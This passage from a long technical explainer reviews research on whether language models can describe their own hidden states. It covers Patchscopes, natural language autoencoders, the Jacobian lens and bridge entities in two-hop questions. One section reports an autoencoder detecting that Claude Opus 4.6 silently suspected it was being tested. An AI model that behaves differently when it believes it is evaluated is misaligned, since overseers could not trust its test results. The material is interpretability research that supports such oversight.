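When the inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, the verbalizer still gave the country that the name suggests, and did so even more reliably than when the inspected model had learned that country. Patchscopes got 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the shuffled board games right, but it has one attempt for every layer it patches into. The text-only model got 19% on both with the same number of attempts.

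The zero for fantasy facts is harder to interpret. The inspected model had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about the people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But a model's weights can store a fact that is absent from a particular hidden state, and nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the model to recall his country. On a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe trained directly on the states averaged only 25% accuracy on new people. So the states may have contained little information for any method to extract. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did recover some facts about fictional people, so a verbalizer can sometimes report facts it was never taught.

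The reverse mismatch is more damaging. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the larger fantasy set and had it read the states of a plain Llama model that had not been trained on those facts. A verbalizer that reported only what the states contained should have scored zero. It averaged 27%, close to the 24% it averaged when both models had been trained on the fantasy facts. Lucky guesses account for part of both scores, but training the inspected model on the facts made no visible difference.

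Another experiment fits the phrase "close to words" almost literally. The inspected model read a description of a person that ended in "Their name is", and a verbalizer that had learned different facts about the same people had to give the name from the inspected model's hidden states. It never produced the full name. It produced part of the name in up to 14% of cases, mainly with states from the last few layers, where the inspected model was already about to write the first name.

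This evidence comes from models of about 8 billion parameters, tested mostly on question answering. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues still think verbalization is promising. They propose a fairer test, which is to find inputs on which the two models disagree and check whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the other model's states.

### The nearest familiar theme

A verbalizer has been trained on a great deal of text and comparatively few hidden states. It is reasonable to expect that it will give an unfamiliar vector the nearest familiar description, and that the surrounding prompt will often determine the rest of what it writes.

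In one small example, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues took states from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked the trained verbalizer for the official currency, adding that it must be the shekel. The verbalizer's answer was the shekel. When they only suggested the forint and said they weren't sure, it gave the New Zealand dollar instead. The state evidently had some influence, but a firm enough hint could outweigh it. A model can also use material from the question to make up an answer. An oracle built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, attributed the reply to how memorable a brand name was.

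An NLA works without a question to guide its descriptions, but they still contain many false statements. To study these false statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims about the text and judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. Some of its judgments were wrong.

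Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a description could correctly identify the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but then cite the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text never mentions. Most of the false claims fit the text's theme in this way. The sceptic would expect this from a reader that finds the theme and fills in the rest. But the Emirates Stadium error has the same form, and it came from a model trained only to recover the text. Perhaps a single state encodes the theme more reliably than the details, and any reader that has to write full sentences will invent what is missing.

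The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This makes sense if a wrong detail can still convey the right theme. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor even when the chronicle isn't in the text. The training reward therefore does little to remove such errors. The trend was noisy within individual texts, so the change in reconstruction is a poor test of whether any particular claim is true.

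The researchers also compared the description at the last token of a text with those at the preceding tokens, and found that repeated claims were true more often than claims that appeared once. They therefore trust repeated themes over isolated details when they read descriptions. That rule is sensible for claims about the text, but it could be a bad one for wordless states. A theme lasts for paragraphs, while an intermediate result may exist at only one token, so a correct description of it would look like a confabulation.

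Finally, reconstruction improved steadily throughout training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the training does not directly encourage confabulation, though they would have expected it to reduce confabulation because true claims are more useful. A sceptic can add that if the verbalizer had been learning to extract finer content from the state, its details should have become more accurate. However, the same NLAs improved on tests of what the descriptions reveal, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

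The analysis covers only claims that anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model is thinking have no such check, and the sceptic sees no reason to trust them more. (Confabulated accounts of mathematical reasoning raise the same worry.)

### Descriptions that change with the state

One set of experiments contradicts the hypothesis that verbalizers report only the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects that it is being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged a response if the NLA's description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged 4% of a sample of ordinary coding sessions, but the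 flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

The text alone could explain the results so far, since evaluations tend to be recognizable from their wording. But the researchers then changed the states directly. They took the difference between the states for a prompt that announced a test and those for a matched prompt that didn't, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream at every layer while the model responded. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector made the descriptions mention testing more often and subtracting it made them mention testing less often, even on multiple-choice exams where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

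The intervention may have altered the responses in subtler ways that the verbalizer could pick up, but the simplest explanation is that the descriptions followed the vector. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can report something absent from the input, which refutes the crudest version of the deflationary view. It doesn't refute the more careful version, because the researchers made the vector from a sentence about testing, a familiar theme that language already has words for.

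### Shared coordinates or introspection

One could argue that self-decoding has an advantage over other readers because a model has special access to its own workings, including those it has no words for. The best evidence for such access comes from Li, Guo and colleagues, who tested whether models explain themselves better than other models can explain them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and several other models to describe Llama's vectors, and scored each model out of 100 on how well its descriptions predicted where a vector was active. The last column covers differences between the states for two similar sentences.

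| Model that writes the descriptions | Whole states | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 50 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping fitted in advance | 34 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping started at random | 13 | 12 |

Llama-3.1-8B describes its own states better than Qwen and its much larger relative do, but Llama-3-8B, a separate model, describes them just as well. Llama-3-8B has no special access to Llama-3.1-8B's states, so the more likely explanation is that the two models encode things along similar directions. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its states have a different size, so the researchers converted the vectors with a linear mapping. When they fitted that mapping beforehand to make the converted states resemble the larger model's own states for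 the same text, the larger model's score on whole states rose from 13 to 34. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two models' states predicts how good the descriptions are.

Shared coordinates are a practical advantage. With under 1% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on whole states, whereas Qwen reached 46% of a much lower final score. But the advantage is that the model doesn't have to learn a new code, which gives no reason to expect that it can describe the parts of the code it never learned to put into words.

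Reading a vector in a familiar code can't explain the results of another of their experiments, because nobody inserts a vector. The model under study, now Qwen3-8B, answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". A trained explainer reads the same text and predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. With Qwen as the explainer, the prediction was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for an untrained Qwen.

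The explainer may succeed by simulating the model under study. It starts as a copy of that model, so it can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. They argue that for introspection in a strong sense, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot supply, and the model must produce it from a representation about its own states. Simulation can meet the first requirement without the second, as could a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length.

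Singh and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Lindsey (2025), in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept's vector to their states. They reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, then ran trials that added no vector and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported these as injected thoughts. Neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial, even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment does not establish introspection, though they do not conclude that the models lack it.

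Singh and colleagues came closest to testing a wordless state when they modified an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, a model sees sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's own hidden states, and has to label new sentences. The labels originally came from a probe trained to detect unethical acts, and models did well. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgements before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the space of hidden states, and every sentence still had a position along it, but the direction no longer represented right and wrong or anything else with an obvious name. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

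This result fits the sceptic's prediction that a model can report a property of its own states only when the property lines up with a meaning. However, the model had to learn the labels from examples in a prompt, with no training. It may also make no use of the direction chosen for the test. A character count is a fairer test because the model demonstrably relies on it.

### A prediction for the character count

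Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku is 43 characters into a line of a text about Korean history, and a verbalizer describes the hidden state that holds this count. The deflationary view predicts a confident description of Korean history, perhaps with an invented chronicle and a remark about formatting. The description would include no number, or only one that the verbalizer could estimate from the words it had recovered.

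An intervention could refute this view. Researchers would leave the text unchanged and move the state along the curved surface that represents the character count, for example from 43 to 12. A verbalizer that works from themes or recovered text should then give the same description as before. If it instead described a line of about 12 characters, and its descriptions continued to match the count as researchers tried other values, neither themes nor recovered text could explain the result. The verbalizer must not have trained on labelled counts; otherwise a sceptic could argue that training had supplied the missing words.

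If the description did not change, that would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because training may have rewarded the verbalizer too little for mentioning the count.

The sceptic also needs a test of closeness to words that doesn't depend on the description. Otherwise the sceptic could answer every successful description by saying that the state must have been close to words, and no result could count against the view. A state might qualify as close if the logit lens turns it into relevant tokens, if a text-only model can infer its content, or if people often write about its topic. The vector for being tested meets the last criterion. The altered count would have a much weaker claim, since the text still gives the old number and people rarely write about how many characters they are into a line.

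## The view that models hold a small verbalizable part inside a larger wordless one

Optimists and sceptics could both use a measure of how close a state is to words that doesn't depend on anyone's description of the state. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it to argue that models have a small set of representations they can report in words and a much larger amount of processing they can't. If this is right, a self-decoded description could be accurate about the reportable part of a state and still omit most of what the model is using.

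### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the output matrix to a state as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of what those layers do. Suppose we nudge the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ by a tiny amount. The nudge changes the final-layer state at that token and at later tokens $t'$, and for small nudges the change is linear. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: each entry tells us how much one number in the final state changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of tokens in a thousand short passages of ordinary text:

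$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then continue as the model does after its last layer, with a rescaling step (norm) and the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

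Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging separates the words a model could produce from the words it is about to produce. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, pushing a state that represents France further towards France makes "Paris" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would connect the state with "Paris". In a prompt about languages, the same push would favour "French". Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages dilutes these prompt-specific effects and leaves mainly a general tendency to produce "France" where the word fits.

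This makes the J-lens a poor predictor of the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, it was worse than even the logit lens in most layers. But on six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered that concept more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens did worst because it is trained to predict the output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

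### How the J-space is defined

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that belongs to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can typically rebuild any state at all. It would therefore mean nothing to say that a state consists of J-lens vectors. The researchers restrict the sum to a few vectors and rule out negative weights:

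$$h_J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0$$

The J-space is the set of all points of this form for a chosen $k$, usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a state $h$ is the nearest such point, $h_J$, which an algorithm finds approximately by choosing vectors one at a time. The remainder is $h - h_J$.

The J-space isn't an ordinary subspace, as a small example shows. If three arrows on a sheet of paper point 60 degrees apart and $k$ is 1, the J-space is just three rays, although the arrows together span the whole sheet. A state on one of the rays lies entirely in the J-space. A state midway between two neighbouring rays is 30 degrees from each, so its J-space component accounts for $\cos^2 30^\circ$, or 75%, of its squared length. The shares of variance in the experiments below are fractions of this kind.

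### Swapping one part of a concept at a time

To test whether the J-space matters for verbal report, Gurnee's group asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout. They then exchanged soccer for rugby inside the model. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the exchange reads the state's coordinates along them, swaps the two numbers, and writes them back:

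$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h \rightarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the coordinates even when the vectors aren't at right angles, and $\sigma$ swaps those coordinates. Everything else in the state stays the same. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

That result alone isn't very surprising, as *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out, because the researchers had built J-lens vectors from directions that influence what the model says. A better test starts from a representation of soccer that they found without the lens. To get a vector for each concept, they recorded the model's state just before its reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average state over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a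 remainder.

The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. The researchers repeated the swaps across fourteen categories, always choosing a target outside the model's ten most likely answers. They scaled every change to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
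| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Scaling the two components to equal length makes the J-space component almost four times larger, relative to the remainder, than it is in the original vector. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance has about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. The experiment shows that the J-space direction is far more effective than the remainder at equal length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

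The other 93% of the variance lies outside the J-space, even though soccer has a name. This part is wordless only in the sense that it does little to make the model say "soccer". What it represents may still be easy to describe, and another reader might learn to recognise soccer from it.

### Reporting an injected thought

A second experiment comes closer to self-decoding, because the model has to describe a vector inserted from outside. The researchers told the model that a researcher may have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model guessed an elephant by default. They saw that "elephant" was already prominent in the J-lens readout while the model was processing the question, so they added other J-lens vectors to the model's hidden states over the user's message.

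The model named the injected concept in a majority of trials. With the vector for lightning, for example, it wrote "lightning" where the reply called for the content of the thought, and not before. The J-space components of concept vectors led the model to name the concept nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainders produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

Singh and colleagues had shown that models confuse injected thoughts with unusual prompts. That finding matters less here because the question is which concept the model names, not whether it can tell how the concept got there. The experiment also gives some idea of how the report comes about. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying J-lens vectors between tokens, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random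 heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

The remainder still had a small effect in both experiments, and the researchers suspected that later layers were turning it into J-space content. To check, they repeated the trials while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every token and layer. The remainder then had no effect on the swaps and almost none on the injections.

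The clamp is weaker evidence than it appears. In the last few layers, J-lens vectors nearly coincide with rows of the output matrix, so fixing the coordinate for "rugby" there also fixes most of the score for the word "rugby". The clamp would therefore seem to block any route to that word, whether or not the route passes through a special set of representations in the middle of the network. The same control on two-step questions avoids much of this problem because the clamped concept isn't the answer.

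### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space component is also a small part of whole hidden states. At the layers the researchers measured, it never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. But *J-Space* warns that variance doesn't measure the amount of information. A direction that varies a lot can distinguish only a few cases, so a component that explains little of the variance can still make an important distinction.

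To find out what the rest contains, Gurnee's group passed the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature through the J-lens and measured whether the resulting scores were concentrated on a few tokens or spread over the vocabulary. They used excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few values are far from the others.

A feature for numeric limits scored 20.9. Its top tokens were forms of the word "limit" in several languages, and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write that word. Most features scored far lower. Even at the layer with the highest share, only about 15% counted as belonging to the J-space, after the researchers excluded features that simply trigger the next word. Features for syntax and bookkeeping typically scored low, such as those for the loop variable in a countdown loop, Markdown headings in academic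 papers, and the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The researchers say that such features encode no nameable concept, but a phrase can describe them exactly, as it can the character count. The model may normally have no way to talk about them, though training might enable it to do so. Li, Guo and colleagues, for instance, taught Llama 3.1 8B to describe sparse autoencoder features held out of its training. If Llama's features divide in roughly the same way as Claude's, many of the features it described must lie outside the J-space.

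A model can also use information outside the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language it had read, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. These results held across eight passages, so the model must have a usable representation of the language that the swap leaves intact.

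The two kinds of representation can even disagree. In another experiment, the prompt contained JavaScript code and an instruction to imagine that it was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens readout by several standard deviations. The researchers also used a linear probe that distinguished real Python from other code, after removing the probe's J-space component. The instruction barely moved this probe, although real Python code moved it a great deal. A verbalizer that relied on the J-space might therefore describe the state as Python, which would match what the model had been told to imagine but not how it had parsed the code.

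### Whether self-decoding reads only the J-space

All this evidence concerns words a model produces in its ordinary runs. Unlike a J-lens readout, a patched description passes through many nonlinear layers and can use whole sentences, so it could be good even for a state whose J-lens readout is poor.

Even so, it is reasonable to expect descriptions from untrained self-decoding to depend mostly on the J-space component. SelfIE's set-up closely resembles the injected-thought experiment, in which the model could name a concept from its J-space component but rarely from the remainder. The describing run probably also needs the J-space to produce its description, since SelfIE's usual prompt asks for a summary. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the strongest version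 of this ablation its summaries became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Trained verbalizers could behave differently, because fine-tuning changes the weights that interpret the vector. A linear map from the remainder of "soccer" to the word "soccer" may be easy to learn, even if the original model has no such map. The J-space results describe what the original model does with its states and don't limit what a modified copy could learn.

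A direct test would split hidden states into the two parts and give each part to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions from the J-space component matched those from the whole state, while the remainder produced vague or unrelated text, the view would apply to that verbalizer. The experimenters would have to account for vector length, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracle rescales every vector it receives. A component with 10% of a state's variance would end up about three times as long, relative to the placeholder's state, as it was within the whole. Both parts would also be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training, which might be enough to explain a failure.

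If the verbalizer succeeded on the remainder by outputting "soccer", it would have translated a wordless encoding of a named concept. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the verbalizer could describe bookkeeping. Testing that would require remainders from states that share a topic but differ in a known detail, such as whether the current token is the first or last digit of a page range.

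### Why reconstruction scores are so much higher

The J-space figures appear to conflict with those for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A J-space component explains at most 10% of a state's variance, whereas the reconstructions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs produced from text explained 60% to 80%. If only a tenth of the state is verbalizable, it is hard to see how a verbal description could recover more than half of it.

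The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The J-space figure measures how well a sum of about 25 fixed vectors, one per token, matches the state, after subtracting what random vectors would achieve. An NLA's description can be hundreds of tokens long, and its reconstructor has many nonlinear layers.

We can get a rough idea of what an NLA must recover by treating the two parts of the state as uncorrelated. Let $s$ be the J-space share of the variance, and let $f_J$ and $f_R$ be the fractions of each part that the reconstructor predicts. Then

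$$\mathrm{FVE} = s\,f_J + (1-s)\,f_R$$

With $s = 0.1$, perfectly reconstructing the J-space component alone would give an FVE of 0.1. To reach 0.7, the reconstructor would also have to predict two thirds of the remainder, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.7$. The true figures will differ because the measurements come from different models and layers and use different baselines, but the gap is so large that an NLA must be recovering a good deal of what lies outside the J-space.

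But the reconstructor can predict features that the description doesn't state. Suppose a description reads "a recipe in Markdown, partway through the third step". It doesn't mention imperative verbs, list indentation or English word order, but a language model that reads it can still produce a state with suitable features for all three, because recipes nearly always have them. A description can therefore leave out this bookkeeping and still yield a high FVE, and a person reading it would learn about the bookkeeping only by making the same inference.

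Measuring FVE within a passage could help separate the two possibilities. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a format, so describing the topic and format explains little of the difference between their states. If the reconstructor could still distinguish the states, the descriptions would have to contain more local information. Researchers could then check whether that information was bookkeeping or just the most recent words.

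Gurnee's group also compared the two methods as investigative tools. They tried to predict which states an NLA had flagged for suspicion of being tested, using J-lens scores for just two words, "fictional" and "simulation", measured against a set of unrelated words. The flagged state in a pair of one flagged and one unflagged state had the higher score about 85% of the time.

They then gave an automated investigator either NLA descriptions or the top 25 J-lens tokens and had it assess eighteen claims about six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens tokens as with the NLA descriptions, so a list of words apparently captured most of what made the descriptions useful in those cases.

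The J-lens did worse on the other two, one of which is hard to interpret. In that case, a user describes their despair in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 replies in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The J-lens readout contained no Russian-related tokens before the word "vodka". The NLA may have found information outside the J-space, or its verbalizer may have added a detail that the state didn't contain. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study.

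### Phrases and other gaps in the J-lens

The size of the J-space depends on the vocabulary that defines it. The J-lens has no vector for "blackmail", because that word takes more than one token, so its readout contains the fragment "black". An important idea with no short name may be spread thinly over many tokens. Adding vectors for phrases would enlarge the J-space to include some of what now counts as wordless.

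Gurnee's group tried this with what they call an oracle lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that lead up to the word and derived a vector from the average state at the end of those passages. They then trained one model to predict such vectors for longer phrases and a second model to propose phrases whose vectors add up to a given state. While Claude Haiku 4.5 was reading faulty code, the oracle lens returned "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

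On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for single tokens, because the researchers had first rescaled the states so that no direction dominated. They think the oracle lens may extract only the verbalizable part, while an NLA is meant to rebuild the whole state. They also suspect that the lens's phrases contain less invented content, since the model that turns phrases into vectors stays fixed and can't adapt to a private code.

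Even a one-token name doesn't guarantee that the lens will find a concept. When the researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words, it did so in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. Like a list of sparse autoencoder entries, a J-lens readout lacks grammar, and some readouts make no sense.

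### Outside commentary and open models

The researchers borrowed the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control, while most processing is unconscious. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) welcome the parallel but raise several doubts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note that about 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, though many of the tokens may be redundant.

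Dehaene and Naccache also observe that the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else. The boundary between the verbalizable and wordless parts of a state therefore depends on the chosen set of vectors, and could fall elsewhere with a different lens. They also point to earlier findings that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used, so a model may be able to report a result without being able to report the process that produced it.

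Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and supported an interactive demonstration on open models. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

The explainer *J-Space* includes a smaller check on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt that mentioned an animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens can find an unspoken concept earlier, but the check used only one prompt and no intervention. It also doesn't test whether Gemma's reports depend on a small part of its hidden states.

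## Unstated intermediate entities in multi-hop questions

If self-decoding can describe anything that a text leaves unsaid, it should be able to describe a bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer in a two-step question. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a verbalizer can't copy it. But English has a common word for the animal, and models have seen it in many kinds of sentences.

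### Decoding the spider

To look for the bridge, a researcher runs the question through the model and saves a hidden state. The best token to take it from is probably "webs", because the description of the animal is complete there. Another candidate is the last token, "is", from which the model produces its answer. The researcher then puts the saved state in place of the "x" in the Patchscopes prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and lets the model continue the text.

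A continuation such as "spider, an animal with eight legs" would count as a success. "Webs, nets of sticky thread" would only describe the word at that position, and "eight" would give the answer without identifying the intermediate entity.

Even when the description mentions a spider, the model may not have identified the animal before the researcher saved the state. The state may hold only something like "animal that spins webs", and the describing run may infer "spider" from that, just as it can turn "United States" into "New York City". Both runs use the same model, so if the first can identify the animal that spins webs, the second can too.

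### Two-hop questions from Wikidata

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test with patched descriptions. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts. For example, in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the unstated bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

A model might answer this question without using the bridge if it had learned to associate the song directly with Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues therefore tested six open models and removed, for each one, any question that the model could still answer with a part missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They made two sets of between 172 and 656 questions per model. In one set, the model got both the first step and the whole question right. In the other, it got each step right on its own but the whole question wrong.

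They took hidden states from two tokens, the last of the first hop ("Imagine") and the last of the question ("is"). They inserted the state from each layer into each layer of the describing run and sampled three continuations each time. The middle columns of this table show the share of questions for which at least one continuation named the bridge entity.

| Model | Bridge named from end of first hop (right / wrong answers) | Bridge named from last token (right / wrong answers) | Wrong answers repaired by back-patching (end of first hop / last token) |
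|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 41% / 36% | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 34% / 37% | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 37% / 25% | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 46% / 46% | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 75% / 67% | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 66% / 42% | 63% / 62% |

Biran and colleagues regard their results as lower bounds, because decoding is approximate and can miss what a state contains. But the scoring may also count some lucky hits, because a model with 32 layers gets about 3,000 chances to name the bridge for each token.

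In the table's first pair of figures, Llama 3 8B had the bridge available equally often whether it answered correctly or not, and Pythia 6.9B had it slightly more often when it was wrong. So a model can resolve the first hop and still fail the question.

Biran and colleagues attribute some wrong answers to the bridge entity emerging too late. The second hop needs a fact about John Lennon, but the layers that could supply it may come before the layer where his name emerges. In four of the six models, the bridge first appeared at a later layer, on average, when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

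Back-patching tests this explanation by passing a late-layer state through earlier layers again. The researchers save the state, rerun the same question, and insert the state at the same token but at an earlier layer. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already corrected some multi-hop errors by moving the state likely to hold the bridge entity to the position of the second question's subject, but their method requires knowing how the question is structured. Back-patching the last token doesn't require this knowledge.

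These repair rates are best cases because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Still, the rates would be hard to explain if the models simply lacked the facts.

### A reader trained to name topics

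Untrained patching misses the bridge in many of these questions, and a little training helps a great deal. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model frozen and trained only a small adapter that converts a state before insertion:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector, so there are 4,097 trained numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data paired states for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics with descriptions of those topics.

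The adapter was tested on 500 two-hop questions that the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning. One was "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the unstated bridge entity is Plato. With the adapter, at least one description named the bridge entity for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% for untrained SelfIE.

These figures also count a success if any description names the bridge, at any layer and any token, with ten descriptions for each combination. Where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.4% of the untrained method's named the bridge. Many of the rest come from places where the bridge could not yet have appeared, such as the tokens before "Republic". But a researcher who didn't already know to look for Plato would have to pick him out from thousands of other descriptions.

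The adapter succeeds in large part because of the kind of answer it learned to give. When Pepper and colleagues trained similar adapters on sparse autoencoder features, the vector $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Because $b$ is the same for every state, it can't carry any information about Plato. It steers the model towards a certain type of description. Famous people and places are typical Wikipedia topics, so an adapter trained on Wikipedia is well suited to describing them. An adapter trained on feature labels found the bridge for only 66% of the questions and often described the current token instead.

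### Reading the entity or working it out

These success rates don't show whether the reader found the bridge in the hidden state or worked it out itself. Both studies selected questions whose first hop the model could answer on its own, so the reader always had the knowledge it needed to work out the bridge. If it did so, that would also explain why Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge about as often when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right. In those cases, the inspected run might never have identified John Lennon, while the describing run, with a simpler task and more layers available, did.

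Readouts that can't perform such a lookup are better evidence. In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues' successes with states from later layers came almost entirely from insertions after the final layer, where only the output matrix remains, and it can't look up who performed a song. But their successes with states from early layers came from insertions with layers still to run, and those layers could have done the lookup.

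Pepper and colleagues also compared their adapter with linear probes. A probe maps a state to a point in the space of a text-embedding model, which places texts with related meanings close together, and then selects the nearest entity from a fixed list. The probes found the bridge at some layer or token for 86% of the questions. A linear map can't look up much by itself, so this suggests that the states already held most of the necessary information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a text about *The Republic* is itself close to a text about Plato, so a probe that had found only the book might still have selected its author.

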